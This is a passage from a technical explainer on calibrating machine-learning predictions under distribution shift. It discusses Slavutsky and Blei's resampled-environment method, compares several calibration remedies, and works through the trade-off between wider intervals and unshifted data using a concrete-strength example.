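Taken literally, this prior is very strong. It is equivalent to adding one invented example of each class at every training input, so the predicted probability of a positive label would be about two-thirds in a region where every real label is positive. In their experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the term containing the prior by between 0.001 and 0.01, so each invented example counts at most a hundredth as much as a real one.

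The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data, and keep its internal features fixed.
2. Draw pairs of random samples from the training data, with replacement. One sample in each pair serves as training data and the other, of 20 to 50 rows, as a simulated target.
3. Train a second network that takes the average features of the training sample and the features of one simulated target input. It outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the final layer.
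4. Adjust the second network to fit the labels and stay close to the prior, with a penalty if its loss varies between the simulated environments.

For a new input, the second network supplies a distribution of final-layer weights, and the spread of the resulting predictions is the uncertainty.

Slavutsky and Blei compared the new method with three others that raise uncertainty with distance from the training data: SNGP, DUE and density uncertainty layers (DUL). In a simulated classification task, the training data had no inputs in the middle of the range. The new method's calibration error was 0.011, against 0.018 for DUL, 0.034 for DUE and 0.099 for SNGP. In a simulated regression, the training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. The new method's typical error was 0.068, against 0.081 for the best competitor, and plots show that its intervals widen correctly as the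 noise grows.

The experiments on real data measured only accuracy and squared error, so they don't show whether the new method's uncertainty was well calibrated. The method was the most accurate on all three distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and all three tasks with photographs of faces, and it had the lowest average error on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. The comparison did not include ensembles or temperature scaling.

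### What resampling can and cannot imitate

A small sample often has an unusual mix of inputs. If a quarter of the training specimens are 28 days old, then about one in every 70 samples of 20 specimens will have at least half its specimens at that age. But no sample will contain a 90-day specimen, however many samples the practitioner draws.

Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably come close to the unknown target. The theorem divides the input space into bins and assumes that every bin with target inputs also has training inputs. Their extension drops any bins that have no training inputs. If a hard cut at 28 days separated the training specimens from the target specimens, and the bins separated young specimens from old ones, the extension would drop every bin with target inputs.

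Even where the theorem applies, it may require an impractical number of simulated environments, because its bound on that number grows exponentially as the permitted distance from the target shrinks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 per cent of the training images and 90 per cent of the test images were distorted. Training used 250 simulated environments of 20 images each, ten in each of 25 steps. The most distorted of these would typically contain six or seven distorted images, but matching the target would take 18, so the theorem can't explain the gain in accuracy.

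The simulated regression involved extrapolation, since half the test inputs lay above 0.5 and no simulated target contained such an input. The good predictions above 0.5 must therefore have come from how the network continued the trend.

Altering inputs can produce validation data that lie further from the training data than resampling can, since a pixelated photograph may look unlike anything in the training data. This works because pixelating a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label. An engineer cannot similarly turn a 28-day concrete specimen into a 90-day one of known strength without a formula for how concrete hardens, and that formula is what is in doubt.

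### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Needed from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on the target | Labels | The labelled cases represent the rest |
| Temperature fitted with density-ratio weights | Inputs | The source covers the target, and the relation of output to input is unchanged |
| Matched surrogate set | Inputs | Equal average confidence calls for equal correction |
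| Transductive dropout | Inputs, before training | The relation is unchanged, and uncertainty should be higher where the source is sparse |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | Inputs, before training | The relation is unchanged, and estimates of correctness learned on the source hold on the target |
| All surrogate sets together | Nothing | The alteration does about as much harm as the real shift |
| Resampled environments | Nothing | The target is a new mix of familiar inputs |

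Target labels are by far the strongest of these. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, calibration with target labels brought the error below 0.04 for every network and target. Fitting a single temperature may not require many labels. In the earlier example, where confidence was 90 per cent and accuracy 70 per cent, a random sample of 100 labelled target cases would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, small enough to reveal the 20-point gap.

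### The cost when nothing has shifted

Lower confidence and wider intervals are needlessly cautious if the deployment data are familiar. With the temperature of 4.72 from the first example, the model would be right on 90 per cent of familiar cases but only 70 per cent confident. Salvador and colleagues found that fitting one temperature on all six sets worsened calibration under mild distortion. Roschewitz and colleagues report that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the Gaussian-process output layer that reduced overconfidence under cloud had a calibration error of about 0.108 on clear images, higher than the ordinary layer's.

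Prediction sets show the same trade-off. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrates on target inputs without true labels. On distorted images, its preferred version kept coverage much closer to the intended level than source calibration did, but its sets were larger, especially under heavy distortion.

Preparing a network for shift does not always make its calibration much worse on unshifted data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) trains networks for shift without any target data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its calibration error for one network was 0.007, compared with 0.011 for standard training followed by temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, its error was slightly higher than the baseline's, at 0.028 compared with 0.023.

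Whether a wider interval is worth its cost depends on how likely the shift is. Take the earlier concrete model, whose typical error is 5 MPa on young specimens and might be 12 MPa on old ones. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the 95 per cent intervals for those two cases are about ±10 and ±24 MPa. These are their average interval scores, where lower is better:

| Interval | Typical error stays at 5 MPa | Typical error grows to 12 MPa |
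|---|---|---|
| ±10 MPa | 23 | 132 |
| ±24 MPa | 47 | 56 |

Narrow intervals score worse than wide ones when they are wrong, so the wide interval has the better expected score if the chance of the larger error is above about 24 per cent. An engineer needs a figure for the larger error to do this calculation, and can't get one by resampling young specimens.
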